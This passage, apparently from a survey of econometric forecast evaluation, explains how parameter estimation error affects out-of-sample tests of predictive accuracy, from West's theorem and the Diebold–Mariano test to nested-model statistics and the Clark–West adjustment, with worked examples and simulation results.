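In practice the most useful case is $F = 0$. If a researcher estimates a model by least squares and judges it by squared error, then $f = (y - x'\beta)^2$ and

$$F = -2\,E[x'u],$$

where $u$ is the error at the limiting parameters. Least squares drives the parameters to the point where the errors are uncorrelated with the predictors, so this is zero. Expected squared error, drawn as a function of the parameters, is shaped like a bowl, and the limiting parameters lie at the bottom, where the slope is zero. Small estimation errors in either direction make almost no difference to it. The same holds for two models, each at the bottom of its own bowl. So a researcher who compares two non-nested least-squares models by MSE can use the Diebold–Mariano test without a correction, whatever the value of $\pi$. That covers much of the applied work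 that had worried people about the test.

This case also requires less of the estimation method. *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods* (2024) notes that when $F = 0$, West's analysis does not need the formula in step 3 of the expansion. It is enough that the estimation error, multiplied by $\sqrt P$, stays bounded in probability.

Squared error alone doesn't guarantee $F = 0$, though. Anatolyev's exception is a regression whose predictors are correlated with the error, as when price and quantity determine each other. Economists estimate such models with instrumental variables, which use only the variation in the predictors that is unrelated to the error. These coefficients do not minimize expected squared error, so $F$ is not zero.

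Revised data cause the same problem. Statistical agencies publish a first figure for output and correct it later, so a forecaster may estimate a coefficient $b$ mainly from corrected figures and then apply it to first releases. Suppose a first release equals the corrected figure plus unrelated noise with variance $v$. A smaller coefficient would then forecast better, because part of each first release is noise, and $F$ equals $2bv$ instead of zero. Clark and McCracken show more generally that $F$ is usually non-zero when revisions are predictable. One solution, which they credit to Koenig, Dolmas and Piger, is to use first releases for estimation as well as forecasting.

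Estimation error can also drop out under the recursive scheme even though $F$ is not zero. In the constant-mean example, $S_{ff}$, $S_{fh}$ and $S_{hh}$ all equal $\sigma^2$, so

$$\Omega = \sigma^2\,(1 - 2\lambda_{fh} + \lambda_{hh}).$$

Under the recursive scheme $\lambda_{hh}$ is always twice $\lambda_{fh}$, so the last two terms cancel. A positive shock in period 150 raises the forecast error for that period, but it also raises later estimates of the mean and so lowers later forecast errors. This offset cancels the variance that estimation adds, and the cancellation is nearly exact even in modest samples. With $R = P = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the average forecast error has variance 0.01007, compared with 0.01 if the mean were known.

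Under the rolling scheme, the offset is larger than the added variance. At $\pi = 1$, the formula gives $\Omega = 0.667\,\sigma^2$. With 100 observations in each sample and shocks of variance 1, the standard error is about 0.08, compared with 0.10 if estimation error is ignored. A 5% test for bias that uses the larger figure rejects less than 2% of the time, so ignoring estimation error can make a test reject too rarely as well as too often. Here $\Omega$ is $\sigma^2$ multiplied by a factor that depends only on $\pi$, and West and McCracken found that the same rescaling works for several regression-based tests.

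### Least-squares forecasts under an asymmetric loss

Estimation error usually matters when the researcher estimates a model with one loss and judges it with another. A firm that loses more from running out of stock than from holding too much might use the linex loss, one of the measures that Clark and McCracken list. With its asymmetry parameter set to 1, the loss from an error $e$ (outcome minus forecast) is

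$$L(e) = \exp(e) - e - 1.$$

A forecast that is 2 too low costs 4.39, and one that is 2 too high costs 1.14.

Suppose demand is a constant mean plus independent, normally distributed shocks with variance 1. The firm forecasts with a sample average, the least-squares estimate, and wants to compare its forecasts with a consultant's, which are always 1.1 above the true mean. This loss penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high, so the ideal forecast is 0.5 above the mean. The firm's limiting forecast is 0.5 below that ideal, and the consultant's is 0.6 above it. Because of the asymmetry, their expected losses are almost exactly equal, so the hypothesis of equal accuracy at the population level is true.

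The firm's limiting forecast is not at the bottom of the bowl. Raising it slightly would reduce expected loss, and the slope is

$$F = 1 - \sqrt{e} \approx -0.65,$$

with $e$ here the constant 2.718. The other ingredients are $S_{ff} = 2.08$, $S_{fh} = 1.10$, $S_{hh} = 1$ and $B = 1$. At $\pi = 1$ the formula for $\Omega$ gives the following values, along with the rate at which a 5% Diebold–Mariano test would reject the true hypothesis in large samples.

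| Scheme | $\Omega$ | Rejection rate without a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.50 | 7.4% |
| Recursive | 1.90 | 4.0% |
| Rolling | 1.65 | 2.8% |

These distortions are moderate. Under the fixed scheme they grow with $\pi$, and the test would reject 17% of the time if there were five times as many evaluation observations as estimation observations.

The firm could avoid the correction by choosing the forecast that minimizes average linex loss in the estimation sample. Its limiting forecast would then minimize expected linex loss, so $F$ would be zero. Clark and McCracken describe using the same measure of accuracy to estimate and judge the models as the most natural way for estimation error to become irrelevant. Estimating this way would also give the firm better forecasts, which seems the stronger reason to do it.

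### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that both samples grow without bound. $P/R$ may approach any finite number under the fixed and rolling schemes, and may also grow without bound under the recursive scheme. The theory therefore doesn't cover a rolling window that stays short while the evaluation sample grows, because the estimates would never converge. Giacomini and White later developed a different theory for that case. Because West's result relies on both samples being large, the approximation may be poor if either is short.

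West also requires stationarity, dependence that fades as observations get further apart in time, and enough finite moments to limit the influence of extreme values. The heavy-tailed losses that Frederiksen and colleagues studied violate the moment conditions. A lasting change in the economy violates stationarity, since the parameters may then have no single limiting value. West and McCracken note that the conditions also exclude series with a unit root, such as a random walk, which do not tend to return to a fixed level. A researcher can often avoid this restriction by modelling changes instead of levels.

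Unit roots are harder to avoid with cointegrated series, which wander individually but keep a stable relation to each other. Short- and long-term interest rates often behave roughly this way, and a model of their changes may need to include the gap between their levels. In *Predictive Ability With Cointegrated Variables*, Corradi, Swanson and Olivetti (2001) studied the case where the forecaster must estimate that relation. If the loss is squared error, or if $\pi = 0$, the effect of estimation error disappears and the standard Diebold–Mariano test remains valid. For other losses with $\pi$ above zero, West's normal distribution no longer applies in general. The error in estimating the relation has a different kind of distribution and is not independent of the chance variation in the losses, and Corradi and colleagues could not derive a covariance between the two. In their simulations, which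 included squared-error comparisons, the tests had reasonable size once $R$ and $P$ were both above 50.

The expansion requires a loss with a derivative. This rules out absolute error, which has a kink at zero, and any score that only counts whether a forecast got the direction right. McCracken relaxed the condition in 2000 by requiring only the expected loss to be smooth. Expected absolute error usually is, because averaging over a continuous range of outcomes removes the kink. When the forecast is a constant, $F$ for absolute error is the share of outcomes below the limiting forecast minus the share above it. If a least-squares forecaster predicts the mean of a skewed series and 63% of outcomes fall below that mean, $F$ is $0.63 - 0.37 = 0.26$, and estimation error matters. If the distribution is symmetric, $F$ is zero.

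The number of parameters must stay fixed as the samples grow, so in practice it should be small relative to the sample sizes. Anatolyev cites a survey by Stock and Watson that mentions macroeconomic studies with 20 to 447 predictors. With so many, the curvature that the straight-line approximation leaves out can matter. In one of Anatolyev's examples, a researcher uses $m$ unrelated, normally distributed predictors and tests a hypothesis about the error variance, whose true value is 1. Estimation adds about $m/R$ to the average squared error. With 10 predictors and $R = P = 100$, that is 0.10, compared with a standard error of 0.14, and a 5% test rejects the true value about 11% of the time. West's formula makes no correction here because $F = 0$, so Anatolyev subtracts an estimate of the added squared error before testing. When $F$ is not zero, many predictors mainly increase the variance,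 and West's correction still works if $P$ is kept in balance with $R/m$, the number of estimation observations per predictor.

Finally, $\Omega$ must be positive. This condition fails in the most common comparison, between a benchmark and a larger model that contains it, because when the two models are equally accurate, they make identical forecasts at their limiting parameters.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem describes only large samples. West used simulations to check the procedures in smaller ones. In the abstract of the 1994 working paper, West reported that the procedures "work well". West was a little more guarded in the published abstract, writing that they "can work well in samples of size typically available".

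## Corrected tests and their simulated accuracy: 1998 to 2001

West's formula requires estimates of several matrices, but most researchers who tested forecast errors took their standard errors from a regression package. West and McCracken knew of only one paper that had allowed for parameter estimation error in such tests. In 1998 they showed when the package's standard errors are correct, when multiplying them by a single number fixes them, and what to do in other cases.

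### Four regressions on forecast errors

If a forecast makes full use of the information behind it, nothing in that information should predict its errors. A researcher can check this by regressing the forecast errors on something known when the forecasts were made and testing whether the coefficient is zero. West and McCracken studied four such tests for forecasts made one period ahead:

- **Zero mean error.** The regression contains only a constant. A coefficient other than zero means that the forecasts are biased.
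- **Efficiency.** The regressor is the forecast itself. If errors (outcome minus forecast) tend to be negative when the forecast is high, the forecasts vary too much, and shrinking them towards their average would improve them.
- **Encompassing.** The regressor is a forecast from a competing model. If it predicts the first model's errors, it contains information that the first model lacks. If it doesn't, the first model is said to encompass the second.
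- **Serial correlation.** The regressor is the previous forecast error.

Each test averages $f = g\,v$, where $v$ is the forecast error and $g$ is the regressor. If the hypothesis is true, $f$ has a mean of zero at the limiting parameters.

### When one factor is enough

An observation can affect the average of $f$ as a forecast target and also through the parameter estimates. For the first two tests, these effects have the same form and opposite signs. Take the efficiency test, where $g$ is the forecast $x'\beta^*$. For least squares $h = x\,v$, and the product $FB$ in West's formula is $-\beta^{*\prime}$, so

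$$F B h = -(x'\beta^*)\,v = -f.$$

The same equality holds for the zero-mean test if the forecasting model has an intercept. Substituting it into West's formula for $\Omega$ turns every term into a multiple of $S_{ff}$, as in the constant-mean example:

$$\Omega = \lambda\,S_{ff}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - 2\lambda_{fh} + \lambda_{hh}.$$

| Scheme | $\lambda$ | $\pi = 0.25$ | $\pi = 1$ | $\pi = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
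| Recursive | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rolling, $\pi \le 1$ | $1 - \frac{\pi^2}{3}$ | 0.979 | 0.667 | – |
| Rolling, $\pi > 1$ | $\frac{2}{3\pi}$ | – | – | 0.167 |
| Fixed | $1 + \pi$ | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |

The researcher runs the usual regression and divides the $t$-statistic by $\sqrt\lambda$, with $P/R$ in place of $\pi$. The correction does not require the original data, so a reader can apply it to a published result. If an article reports a $t$-statistic of 2.4 for bias under the fixed scheme with $P = R$, the corrected value is $2.4/\sqrt2 \approx 1.70$, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

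### Adding regressors

The offset is only partial in the other two tests. Estimation error affects forecasts only through the model's predictors, so it affects the test only to the extent that those predictors are correlated with $g$. In an autoregression where each value is half the previous one plus a shock, the predictor is the latest value, and the latest shock accounts for three quarters of its variance. The correct factor for the serial correlation test under the fixed scheme is therefore $1 + 0.75\pi$ instead of $1 + \pi$. This share depends on the model and the data, so no single table of factors works for every application.

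The recursive scheme still needs no correction if the variance of the errors does not depend on the predictors. If it does, as it often may in financial data, the cancellation fails for both tests.

West and McCracken correct the test in these cases by adding the forecasting model's predictors to the test regression. An error in the estimated coefficients changes each forecast error by $-x'(\hat\beta_t - \beta^*)$, which is a combination of the predictors. The coefficients on the added predictors absorb this change, so the usual standard error for the coefficient on $g$ is correct in large samples. The usual standard errors for the added predictors are generally still wrong, but the test doesn't use them.

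In the autoregression, the researcher would regress each error on a constant, the previous error and the latest value of the series. This makes the estimate less precise, because the latest value explains three quarters of the previous error's variance and the regression can use only the rest. The standard error is twice what it would be in the simpler regression if the parameters were known.

The remedy can't replace $\lambda$ in the first two tests. Their regressors are a constant and a combination of the predictors, so adding the predictors would make the regressors perfectly collinear. Encompassing tests have the same problem when the competing model is nested in the first one.

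### How well the corrections worked

West and McCracken simulated 5,000 samples of 200 observations from the same autoregression, with normally distributed shocks. They divided each sample in 15 ways, with $R$ and $P$ each between 25 and 175 and $P/R$ between 1/7 and 7. They deliberately chose a process for which standard large-sample theory works well, so the results show how the tests perform under favourable conditions. All the null hypotheses were true, so the simulations measured size but not power.

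The zero-mean test needs no correction under the recursive scheme, and at the 5% level it rejected between 4.6% and 5.7% of the time. The table gives some of the results for the other schemes. Its "theory" column shows the large-sample rejection rate that the factor $1+\pi$ implies for the uncorrected test.

| $R$ | $P$ | Fixed, uncorrected (theory) | Fixed, uncorrected | Fixed, corrected | Rolling, uncorrected | Rolling, corrected |
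|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 8.0% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 16.6% | 18.6% | 6.4% | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| 25 | 100 | 38.1% | 42.1% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| 25 | 175 | 48.8% | 52.3% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 14.5% |

In the last row, $P/R = 7$ and the uncorrected statistic under the fixed scheme is too large by a factor of $\sqrt8 \approx 2.83$. It exceeds 1.96 in absolute value whenever the correctly scaled statistic exceeds 0.69 in absolute value, which happens about 49% of the time. So West's theory accounts for nearly all of the 52.3%.

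The correction brought the rate down to 9.9%, still about twice the intended 5%. The short estimation sample seems to be the cause. With $R = 25$, the corrected test rejected between 9.0% and 9.9% of the time for every value of $P$, so collecting more forecasts made little difference.

In the efficiency test, the recursive and corrected fixed schemes did well, with rejection rates between 3.1% and 5.8%. The rolling scheme did badly when $P$ was larger than $R$. With $R = 25$, the corrected test rejected a true hypothesis 43% of the time at $P = 50$ and 99.9% of the time at $P = 175$. The uncorrected test rejected it 7.2% of the time at $P = 50$, so the correction made the test less accurate in that case.

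A small bias that disappears in the large-sample theory can explain most of this. An estimation error that makes a forecast too high also makes the forecast error too low. The average product of forecast and error is therefore about $-2/R$ instead of zero, when the model has two estimated parameters. In this autoregression, the test statistic then has its centre near

$$-\frac{\sqrt P\,(2/R)}{\sqrt{\lambda/3}},$$

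where $1/3$ is the variance of the ideal forecasts. Under the rolling scheme $\lambda$ is small when $P/R$ is large, so dividing by $\sqrt\lambda$ magnifies the bias. At $R = 25$ and $P = 50$ the centre is about −1.7, and a normal variable with that centre and a variance of 1 falls outside ±1.96 about 40% of the time.

West and McCracken also ran 1,000 simulations of longer series to see how much data the rolling scheme needs. The last column below shows the result of the bias formula for the same cases, all with $P/R = 2$.

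| $R$ | $P$ | Simulated rejection rate | Rate implied by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 43.0% | 40% |
| 50 | 100 | 23.2% | 22% |
| 100 | 200 | 10.8% | 14% |
| 200 | 400 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 400 | 800 | 6.9% | 7% |

The test improves slowly as the sample grows because halving the bias in the statistic takes four times as much data. With $P/R = 4$ and 1,000 observations, which is more than 80 years of monthly data, the test still rejected 22.9% of the time.

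In the encompassing and serial correlation tests, the added predictors kept the rejection rate close to 5% under the fixed scheme but not under the rolling scheme. At $R = 25$ and $P = 175$, the rolling scheme's rejection rates were 86% for encompassing and 66% for serial correlation, and its encompassing test rejected 17% of the time even at $R = P = 100$. West and McCracken judged the recursive scheme adequate for both tests. That judgment seems generous for encompassing with $R = 25$, where the rejection rate was between 11% and 20%.

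These results are good evidence that the corrections work for the fixed scheme. For rolling forecasts, they give reason to distrust the corrected tests unless the estimation window is long and the evaluation sample is no longer than the window.

### When each forecast adds something

Encompassing tests often reject in both directions, because each model has information that the other lacks. A researcher may then regress the outcome on both forecasts to see how much each contributes, and may use the coefficients to combine the forecasts. *Encompassing Tests When No Model Is Encompassing* (West, 2000) shows that the usual standard errors for these coefficients are too small when the parameters come from a separate, earlier sample. The understatement grows without limit as $\pi$ rises.

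Suppose the outcome is half of one predictor plus half of another plus a shock with variance 0.25, and the predictors are independent with variance 1. Each model uses only one predictor. If the models' parameters were at their limiting values, the coefficient on each forecast would be 1. Under the fixed scheme, the variance of its estimate is $1 + 2\pi$ times the usual variance, so with $P = R$ a nominal 95% confidence interval contains 1 only about 74% of the time. The factor is larger than $1+\pi$ because the omitted predictor adds noise to each model, so the model's own coefficient is estimated less precisely.

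West proposed calculating the full variance instead. In simulations, the resulting intervals could be accurate in samples of ordinary size, though sometimes their coverage was far from the intended level.

### Losses without derivatives

McCracken (2000), in *Robust out-of-sample inference*, redefined $F$ to cover losses such as absolute error. West had defined $F$ as the expected value of the derivative of $f$. McCracken's version, as Clark and McCracken explain, is the derivative of the expected value of $f$. The two definitions are equal for a smooth loss.

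The order matters most for scores that only count events. Suppose a forecaster estimates the mean of a normally distributed series with variance 1 and wants to test whether half of the outcomes lie above the forecast. For each outcome, $f$ is 1 if it lies above and 0 if it lies below. Moving the forecast very slightly almost never changes any of these values, so their derivatives are zero and their average suggests that estimation error is irrelevant. But raising the forecast does lower the probability that an outcome lies above it, at a rate of 0.40, the height of the normal curve at its centre. With $F = -0.40$, the variance under the fixed scheme is

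$$\Omega = 0.25 + 0.16\,\pi.$$

At $\pi = 1$, a 5% test that ignores the second term rejects the true hypothesis about 12.5% of the time.

This changes how $F$ has to be estimated. For absolute error, a researcher can still average derivatives over the evaluation sample, because an error of exactly zero is rare. For a counting score, that average is zero whatever the true $F$, so the researcher needs another method, such as estimating how densely the outcomes cluster around the forecasts.

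The expected loss must still be smooth at the limiting parameters, and it may not be when the outcome takes only a few values. For example, if a central bank moves its interest rate in quarter-point steps, the expected absolute error of a forecast of that rate has a kink at each step.

McCracken focused particularly on testing whether two models have equal mean absolute error, and applied this test and one for equal MSE to predictions of excess returns on the S&P 500 index. In simulations, properly constructed tests for equal absolute error could have more accurate size and greater power.

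### Cointegrated series

Corradi and colleagues still required a smooth loss but no longer required all the series to be stationary. Instead, they assumed that the changes in the series and the gap between them have slightly more than eight finite moments, a demanding condition for heavy-tailed data. Their theory covers the recursive scheme with a finite $\pi$.

Error in estimating a cointegrating relation has an effect on the forecast of order $1/\sqrt R$, the same as for an ordinary parameter. The estimate itself converges faster, with an error of order $1/R$, but the forecaster multiplies that error by the level of a wandering series, which is typically of order $\sqrt R$.

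This effect disappears under squared error, but under other losses it generally prevents the statistic from having West's normal distribution. Corradi and colleagues found that if the series also grow along a steady trend, the trend dominates the wandering and the statistic is again approximately normal. Its variance then includes terms for estimation error, much as in West's formula.

For the remaining cases they suggested a randomized test. The researcher draws a random number from the standard normal distribution, adds the average loss difference multiplied by $P^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.5, and rejects equal accuracy if the total is beyond ±1.96. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the second term shrinks to zero and the random draw gives the right rejection rate. If they are not, the second term grows until it dominates. With $R = P = 250$ and all parameters estimated,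 the test detected a real difference 80% of the time under squared error but only 41% under absolute error. An obvious drawback is that two researchers with the same data can reach different conclusions because they drew different random numbers. Changing the units of the loss can also alter the result.

In their other simulations, which are more useful for applied work, they compared forecasts by squared error with all parameters known, with only the cointegrating relation estimated, and with the short-run coefficients estimated too. Estimating the cointegrating relation alone did little harm to the Diebold–Mariano test. When everything was estimated, the test's power was about 71% at $R = P = 250$.

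Corradi and colleagues then asked which measure of the US money supply best predicts industrial production. They estimated models on monthly data from 1959 and forecast the 180 months from 1983 to 1997. For forecasts one month ahead, $P/R$ was about 0.6, too high to treat as zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test was valid only because they used squared error. When they chose the number of lags by one common criterion, the broader measures M2 and M3 predicted significantly better than the narrow measure M1 at horizons of one and three months. With another criterion, the advantage was significant only at one month. The evidence for forecasts a year ahead was mixed.

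## When one model contains the other: 2001 to 2007

West's theorem gives no usable test of the hypothesis that a larger model's extra predictors are useless, because $\Omega$ is zero when that hypothesis is true. Economists often want to test this hypothesis, for example when they compare a model with a constant expected stock return to one that adds the dividend–price ratio.

### Why the variance disappears

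Consider again a series of independent shocks around a constant mean. Model A always predicts zero. Model B predicts the average of all the observations so far, $m_t$, and the true mean is zero, so B's only parameter is useless. If the next shock is $u_{t+1}$, A's error is $u_{t+1}$ and B's is $u_{t+1} - m_t$. The loss difference (A minus B) is

$$u_{t+1}^2 - (u_{t+1} - m_t)^2 = 2u_{t+1}m_t - m_t^2.$$

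At the limiting parameter value, $m_t$ and the loss difference are zero in every period, not just on average. The loss difference therefore has no variance or covariance with anything, so $S_{ff}$ and $S_{fh}$ are zero. $F$ is also zero because both models' parameters minimize expected loss, so every term in $\Omega$ is zero.

With real data $m_t$ is never exactly zero, so a researcher can still compute the Diebold–Mariano statistic, and software will report it without a warning. But its numerator and its estimated standard error both shrink towards zero as the samples grow, and their ratio need not be normally distributed. *An Overview of Recent Developments in Forecast Evaluation* (Clark, 2007) points out that all the randomness in the statistic comes from parameter estimation error.

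The *sum* of the loss differences does not vanish. The estimate $m_t$ is typically of order $1/\sqrt R$, so the sum of $P$ terms of the form $2u_{t+1}m_t$ is of order $\sqrt{P/R}$, which stays finite and random when the two samples grow in proportion. In the example with $R = P = 100$ and shocks of variance 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 for the sum and about 0.014 for the average loss difference. Quadrupling both samples leaves the standard deviation of the sum unchanged and divides that of the average by four, whereas the standard deviation of an ordinary average would only halve.

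### Four statistics

Clark and McCracken, in papers published in 2001 and 2005, and McCracken (1999), in *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality*, a paper that finally appeared in 2007, built tests on these sums. Let $\hat e_1$ be the smaller model's forecast error and $\hat e_2$ the larger model's. For each period, define

$$\hat d = \hat e_1^2 - \hat e_2^2, \qquad \hat c = \hat e_1(\hat e_1 - \hat e_2).$$

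With $\hat\sigma_2^2$ for the larger model's MSE, and $\hat S_{dd}$ and $\hat S_{cc}$ for the estimated long-run variances of $\hat d$ and $\hat c$, the four statistics are

$$\text{MSE-}F = \frac{\sum \hat d}{\hat\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \text{MSE-}t = \frac{\sum \hat d}{\sqrt{P\,\hat S_{dd}}}, \qquad \text{ENC-}F = \frac{\sum \hat c}{\hat\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \text{ENC-}t = \frac{\sum \hat c}{\sqrt{P\,\hat S_{cc}}}.$$

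MSE-$t$ is another name for the Diebold–Mariano statistic. If the smaller model has an MSE of 1.02 over 100 forecasts and the larger model has an MSE of 1.00, MSE-$F$ is $100 \times 0.02/1.00 = 2.0$.

The two ENC statistics test encompassing, that is, whether the larger model adds information to the smaller model's forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a combination weight $\eta$ to the larger model's forecast and $1-\eta$ to the smaller one's. Rearranging the combination in terms of errors gives

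$$e_1 = \eta\,(e_1 - e_2) + \text{the combined forecast's error}.$$

If the extra predictors are useless at the limiting parameters, the larger model should get no weight and $e_1$ is uncorrelated with $e_1 - e_2$. If the larger model is correct, the best $\eta$ is 1 and the covariance is positive. So the ENC tests reject only for large positive values. The MSE tests are also one-sided, since useful predictors can only lower the larger model's MSE at the limiting parameters. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee suggested one-sided tests for nested models in 1980.

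### The limiting distributions and the penalty for useless parameters

The formulas are simplest for forecasts one step ahead whose errors are uncorrelated over time and have the same variance whatever the predictors. Call these simple errors. Let $k_w$ be the number of extra parameters in the larger model. Let $W(\omega)$ be a standard Brownian motion with $k_w$ independent components, which is the continuous version of a running sum of shocks, and let $\omega$ be the fraction of the whole sample that has passed. Forecasting starts at $\omega = \lambda = 1/(1+\pi)$ and ends at $\omega = 1$. Under the recursive scheme the limits involve two random quantities:

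$$\Gamma_1 = \int_\lambda^1 \frac{W(\omega)'\,dW(\omega)}{\omega}, \qquad \Gamma_2 = \int_\lambda^1 \frac{W(\omega)'W(\omega)}{\omega^2}\,d\omega.$$

These correspond to the two terms in the constant-mean example. An estimated mean is a running sum divided by the number of observations, so $W(\omega)/\omega$ plays the part of $m_t$, and $dW(\omega)$ is the next shock. $\Gamma_1$ adds up the products $u_{t+1}m_t$, and $\Gamma_2$ adds up the squares $m_t^2$. The limits are

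| Statistic | Limit if the extra predictors are useless |
|---|---|
| MSE-$F$ | $2\Gamma_1 - \Gamma_2$ |
| MSE-$t$ | $(\Gamma_1 - \tfrac12\Gamma_2)/\sqrt{\Gamma_2}$ |
| ENC-$F$ | $\Gamma_1$ |
| ENC-$t$ | $\Gamma_1/\sqrt{\Gamma_2}$ |

$\Gamma_1$ has a mean of zero because a new shock is unrelated to existing estimation error. $\Gamma_2$ is always positive. It comes from estimating parameters whose true values are zero, and only the MSE statistics subtract it.

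The size of the penalty follows from a short calculation. With $t$ observations, each useless coefficient adds about $\sigma^2/t$ to the expected squared forecast error, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shocks. Adding this up over $k_w$ coefficients and all the forecasts, and dividing by $\sigma^2$, gives the mean of MSE-$F$:

$$-k_w\sum_{t=R}^{R+P-1}\frac1t \;\to\; -k_w\ln(1+\pi).$$

With two useless predictors and samples of equal size, the mean is $-2\ln 2 \approx -1.39$. If $R = P = 100$ and the shocks have variance 1, the larger model's MSE should be about 0.014 higher than the smaller one's. Under the fixed and rolling schemes, every forecast uses $R$ observations, so the penalty is $k_w\pi$, which is 2 here.

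Hansen and Timmermann later found a much simpler form for the limit of MSE-$F$, which Clark and McCracken describe in their survey. For simple errors it amounts to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{1+\pi}}\,\left(\chi^2_a - \chi^2_b\right) - k_w\ln(1+\pi),$$

where $\chi^2_a$ and $\chi^2_b$ are independent chi-squared variables with $k_w$ degrees of freedom. For $k_w = 2$ and $\pi = 1$, this quantity is above zero only 19% of the time. So a model with two useless predictors will have the higher MSE in about four comparisons out of five. The 5% critical value is 1.87, and the MSE-$F$ of 2.0 computed above would lead to a rejection.

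For errors that are not simple, the limits also depend on the variances and covariances of the predictors and errors. These differ between data sets, so tables of critical values no longer apply. The exceptions are MSE-$t$ and ENC-$t$ when $k_w = 1$, because the unknown quantity then cancels out.

### What goes wrong with normal critical values

Many researchers compared MSE-$t$ with the normal distribution anyway. The penalty shifts the statistic to the left, and the test rejects only on the right, so it rejects far too rarely. Clark and McCracken simulated forecasts of changes in US inflation under the rolling scheme, with either one or three useless predictors in the larger model. They used a nominal size of 10% and kept $R = 100$ throughout.

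| $P$ | One useless predictor, normal | One, bootstrap | Three useless predictors, normal | Three, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 8.3% | 11.6% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 10.5% | 1.8% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 10.6% | 0.5% | 10.9% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 9.6% |

The normal values do little harm when $P$ is a tenth of $R$, since the penalty is then small. Beyond that, collecting more forecasts makes the test worse. (The bootstrap columns use critical values from simulated data, by a method described below.)

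A test that almost never rejects a true hypothesis also misses real predictive content. Clark and McCracken repeated the exercise with a useful predictor. At $P = 10$ the two sets of critical values gave nearly the same power, about 21% and 23%. At $P = 300$ the test rejected 67% of the time with normal values and 98% with the bootstrap. Some of the many published failures to beat a simple benchmark may therefore be due to the critical values rather than the predictors. Clark also reports that MSE-$F$ has much better power than MSE-$t$.

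### The Clark–West adjustment

Non-standard critical values are a nuisance, and researchers like to compare MSEs. Clark and West proposed a way to keep both the MSE comparison and the normal table. Write $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ for the two forecasts. Algebra alone gives

$$\hat e_1^2 - \hat e_2^2 = -2\hat e_1(\hat y_1 - \hat y_2) - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2.$$

If the extra predictors are useless, the first term on the right should average about zero. The second is never positive, and it produces the leftward shift. Clark and West remove it:

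1. In each period, compute $\hat f = \hat e_1^2 - \left[\hat e_2^2 - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2\right]$.
2. Average $\hat f$ over the evaluation sample.
3. Divide by the usual standard error, using a long-run variance if the forecasts look more than one period ahead.
4. Reject if the ratio is above 1.282 for a 10% test, or above 1.645 for a 5% test.

Suppose the smaller model has an MSE of 1.00, the larger one has an MSE of 1.02, and the mean squared gap between their forecasts is 0.05. The raw difference is −0.02, but the adjusted difference is

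$$1.00 - (1.02 - 0.05) = +0.03.$$

Whether +0.03 is significant depends on its standard error. With simple errors, $\hat f$ has a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{1.00 \times 0.05} \approx 0.45$. Over 100 forecasts, the ratio of +0.03 to its standard error is about 0.7, far too small to reject. With the same averages over 400 forecasts, the ratio would be 1.34, large enough to reject at the 10% level.

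On average, the adjusted difference overstates how much the extra predictors improve the forecast. Suppose the predictors would lower the MSE by $s$ if their coefficients were known, but estimating the coefficients adds $n$ to it. On average, the raw difference is then $s - n$ and the squared gap between the forecasts is $s + n$, so the adjusted difference is $2s$. In the example, $s = 0.015$ and $n = 0.035$, so the predictors contain some information, but estimating their coefficients raises the MSE by more than twice as much as that information lowers it.

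Further algebra shows that $\hat f = 2\hat c$, so the Clark–West statistic is identical to the older ENC-$t$. Clark and West prefer to interpret it as a corrected MSE comparison, and applied researchers seem to have agreed. EconPapers, a bibliographic index, lists more than 1,500 citations of Clark and West's article.

### How normal is it?

Clark and West proved exact normality in large samples for the case where the smaller model has no estimated parameters, as with a random walk, and the larger model uses a rolling window whose length stays fixed as $P$ grows. Because the window is fixed, estimation error does not vanish and the variance stays positive. The benchmark's error cannot be predicted from earlier information, so $\hat f$ has a mean of exactly zero.

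If the smaller model has parameters to estimate, the case for normal critical values rests on simulations, and Clark and West acknowledged that they had "no formal proof". They examined 400 sets of simulated critical values for ENC-$t$ under each scheme, for up to 20 extra predictors and for $P/R$ from 0.1 to 20. The correct 10% value was below 1.282 in all but four rolling cases, where it was 1.29, and the correct 5% value was always above 1.282. A test that uses 1.282 therefore has a true size between 5% and 10%, and one that uses 1.645 has a true size between about 1% and 5%. The tables assume simple errors, although the results carry over to other errors when there is only one extra predictor.

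They then simulated one-step forecasts for 48 combinations of model, scheme and sample size, some with changing error variances. The table gives the median size when the target was 10%. The last column shows power in one hard case, with the recursive scheme, $R = 120$ and $P = 360$, where the dividend–price ratio explains about 5% of the variance of monthly stock returns.

| Test | Median size | Power |
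|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted, normal critical values | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Adjusted, normal critical values | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| Adjusted, bootstrap critical values | 9.6% | 27.0% |
| Adjusted, critical values simulated from the limiting distribution | 11.5% | 28.0% |

The adjustment accounts for most of the improvement, but better critical values also help. In actual stock returns from 1964 to 2004, the adjusted statistic for the dividend–price ratio was 1.17 under the recursive scheme. This is below the standard normal 10% critical value of 1.282 but above the tabulated 10% value for ENC-$t$, so a researcher would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 10% level only with the ENC-$t$ value.

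The approximation is much rougher for forecasts several periods ahead, where it makes the test reject too often rather than too rarely. With forecasts of stock returns 12 months ahead and $R = P = 120$, Clark and West's adjusted test rejected a true hypothesis 18.8% of the time under the rolling scheme instead of 10%. With 720 forecasts it still rejected 11.8% of the time. This happens because a long-run variance is hard to estimate from few observations. Clark and McCracken found a rejection rate of 27.7% for forecasts eight quarters ahead with $R = 80$, only 20 forecasts and three useless predictors. Using a variance estimator whose bandwidth is chosen from the data lowered this to 15.9%.

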